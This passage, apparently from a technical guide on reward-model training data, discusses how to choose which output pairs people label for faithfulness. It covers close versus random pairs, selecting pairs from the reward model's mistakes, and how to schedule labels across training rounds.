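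The same pattern held when choosing among prompts. After training on the 15,000 closest pairs, adding the remaining 5,000 made the model worse.

An existing reward model supplied all the labels in that experiment, which avoids the main problem with close pairs. People find them difficult, take longer to label them and often call a tie, so some of their benefit would disappear with human raters.

For fidelity labels, however, there is another reason to choose pairs that are close in overall quality. Under the assumptions of the earlier 75% example, in which fidelity and polish are independent and equally important to raters, the chance that the overall winner is also the more faithful output depends on how far apart the two are:

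| Difference in overall quality | Chance that the overall winner is more faithful |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% |
| One standard deviation | 84% |
| Two standard deviations | 98% |

A faithfulness label adds almost nothing when one output is far better overall, because the overall choice already indicates which one is more faithful. The label is more informative when the two outputs are about equal overall.

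A scorer trained only on close pairs could learn that clumsy writing is a sign of accuracy, because when two outputs are equally good overall, the more faithful one must be the less polished one. A sensible compromise would be to label 5,000 close pairs and 5,000 random ones. The random half would also show how common each kind of error is in the whole dataset, which a deliberately chosen sample can't do.

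Liu and colleagues used the reward model's mistakes to choose which pairs to label. For each human-labelled pair, they noted the probability $p$ that the reward model gave to the human choice. If the model picked the wrong answer, they retrieved eight similar unlabelled pairs. If it picked the right one, they retrieved $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 led to four pairs and 0.9 led to one. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs. A fidelity project could use the same rule with the scorer's mistakes and have people label the retrieved pairs instead.

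They also gave people the more objective and less controversial pairs first, and discarded any that an annotator could not decide. This is compatible with choosing close pairs, because a model can be unsure about a pair that a person finds easy. For example, a rater who reads both languages can quickly judge a fluent translation with the wrong date. Expensive fidelity labels are best used on pairs like that.

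When Yang and colleagues spread a fixed number of labels over several rounds of training, decreasing the number over time worked better than increasing it. A developer could do the same with fidelity labels but should keep some money for later rounds, because an improved model may make mistakes that were absent from the first sample.
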